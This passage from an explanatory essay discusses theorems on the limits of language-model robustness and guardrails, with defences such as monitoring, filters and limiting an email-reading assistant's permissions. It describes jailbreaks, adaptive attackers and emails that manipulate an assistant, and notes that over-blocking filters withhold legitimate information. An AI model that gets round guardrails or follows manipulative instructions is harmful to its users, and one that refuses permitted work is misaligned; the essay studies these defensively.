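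The theorem assumes noisy data and a model that fits the data closely enough to begin fitting the noise. A developer can avoid its conclusion by stopping training before that point. Large language models may not fit their data that closely anyway. If each of 15 trillion training tokens counted as an example with just ten dimensions, a smooth fit would need 150 trillion parameters, nearly 19,000 times as many as an 8-billion-parameter model has. But the 8-billion-parameter model can hold only a tiny fraction of such a dataset, so it can't be fitting most of it exactly. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends the theorem to models with several outputs and to sequences in which each item depends on earlier ones, both of which are closer to language than the original setting.

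The theorem may matter more for filters, because a classifier trained repeatedly on the same examples could fit them closely enough for the theorem to apply. Bubeck and Sellke show that training a large, robust classifier and then teaching a small one to copy it barely improves the trade-off between size and robustness. If the theorem does apply, a robust filter might have to be large even when the model it guards is small.

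This is evidence against the claim that risk must rise with size, because a model with too few parameters can't be robust in this sense. It doesn't mean that larger chatbots will refuse more reliably, because a chatbot could give similar answers when the wording changes slightly and still help anyone who asked for something harmful.

### Imperfect but safe enough

Ordinary software can't be perfectly safe either. Rice's theorem rules out a perfect malware detector, yet people still run antivirus programs on computers that handle money and medical records. They rely on other protections as well, and Glukhov and colleagues recommend the same approach for language models. A developer can monitor users and control which information and tools each one can reach. For example, an assistant that reads emails from strangers doesn't need permission to send out confidential files. Without that permission,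 it can do less damage if one of those emails manipulates it.

NIST similarly recommends continuously monitoring and updating a system instead of securing it only once. It bases this on a proof, which draws on Kurt Gödel's work in logic, that no fixed set of guardrails can resist every attacker who adapts.

Encryption shows how safe an imperfect system can be. The chance of guessing a 128-bit key is about one in 3 × 10^38, and each extra bit halves it, so a little more work for the defender creates an enormous amount for the attacker. In Wolf and colleagues' theorem, the attacker has the advantage, because when bad behaviour is made a million times rarer, the attacker has to write only a few more sentences. The theorem is therefore a more serious challenge to safety training than a proof that some failure is possible, though the developer can still add filters and monitoring.

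The comparison with software is also too reassuring in some ways. Programmers can often correct a faulty line of code and check the correction, but developers who train a model to resist one jailbreak may not know whether close variants still work. If the model is open-weight, they can't update copies that people have already downloaded. Some harms that a capable model could help cause, such as a biological attack, are much harder to reverse than a stolen password.

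A more capable model may therefore need a lower failure rate to be safe enough. These theorems don't imply this, because they don't measure how much damage a failure does.

Blocking more requests also has risks. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* argues that a filter can suppress information that people need to recognise or respond to danger, so a safety assessment should count what the filter withholds. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) uses games between an attacker and a defender to derive a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness for models that lack situational awareness. Cybersecurity filters already block some legitimate defensive work.

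Developers could aim for a weaker guarantee, such as a minimum amount of effort for any attack of a specified kind. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* acknowledges that its theorem doesn't rule out weaker guarantees. Cryptographers do much the same when they state what an attacker can do and estimate how much computation a successful attack would take.
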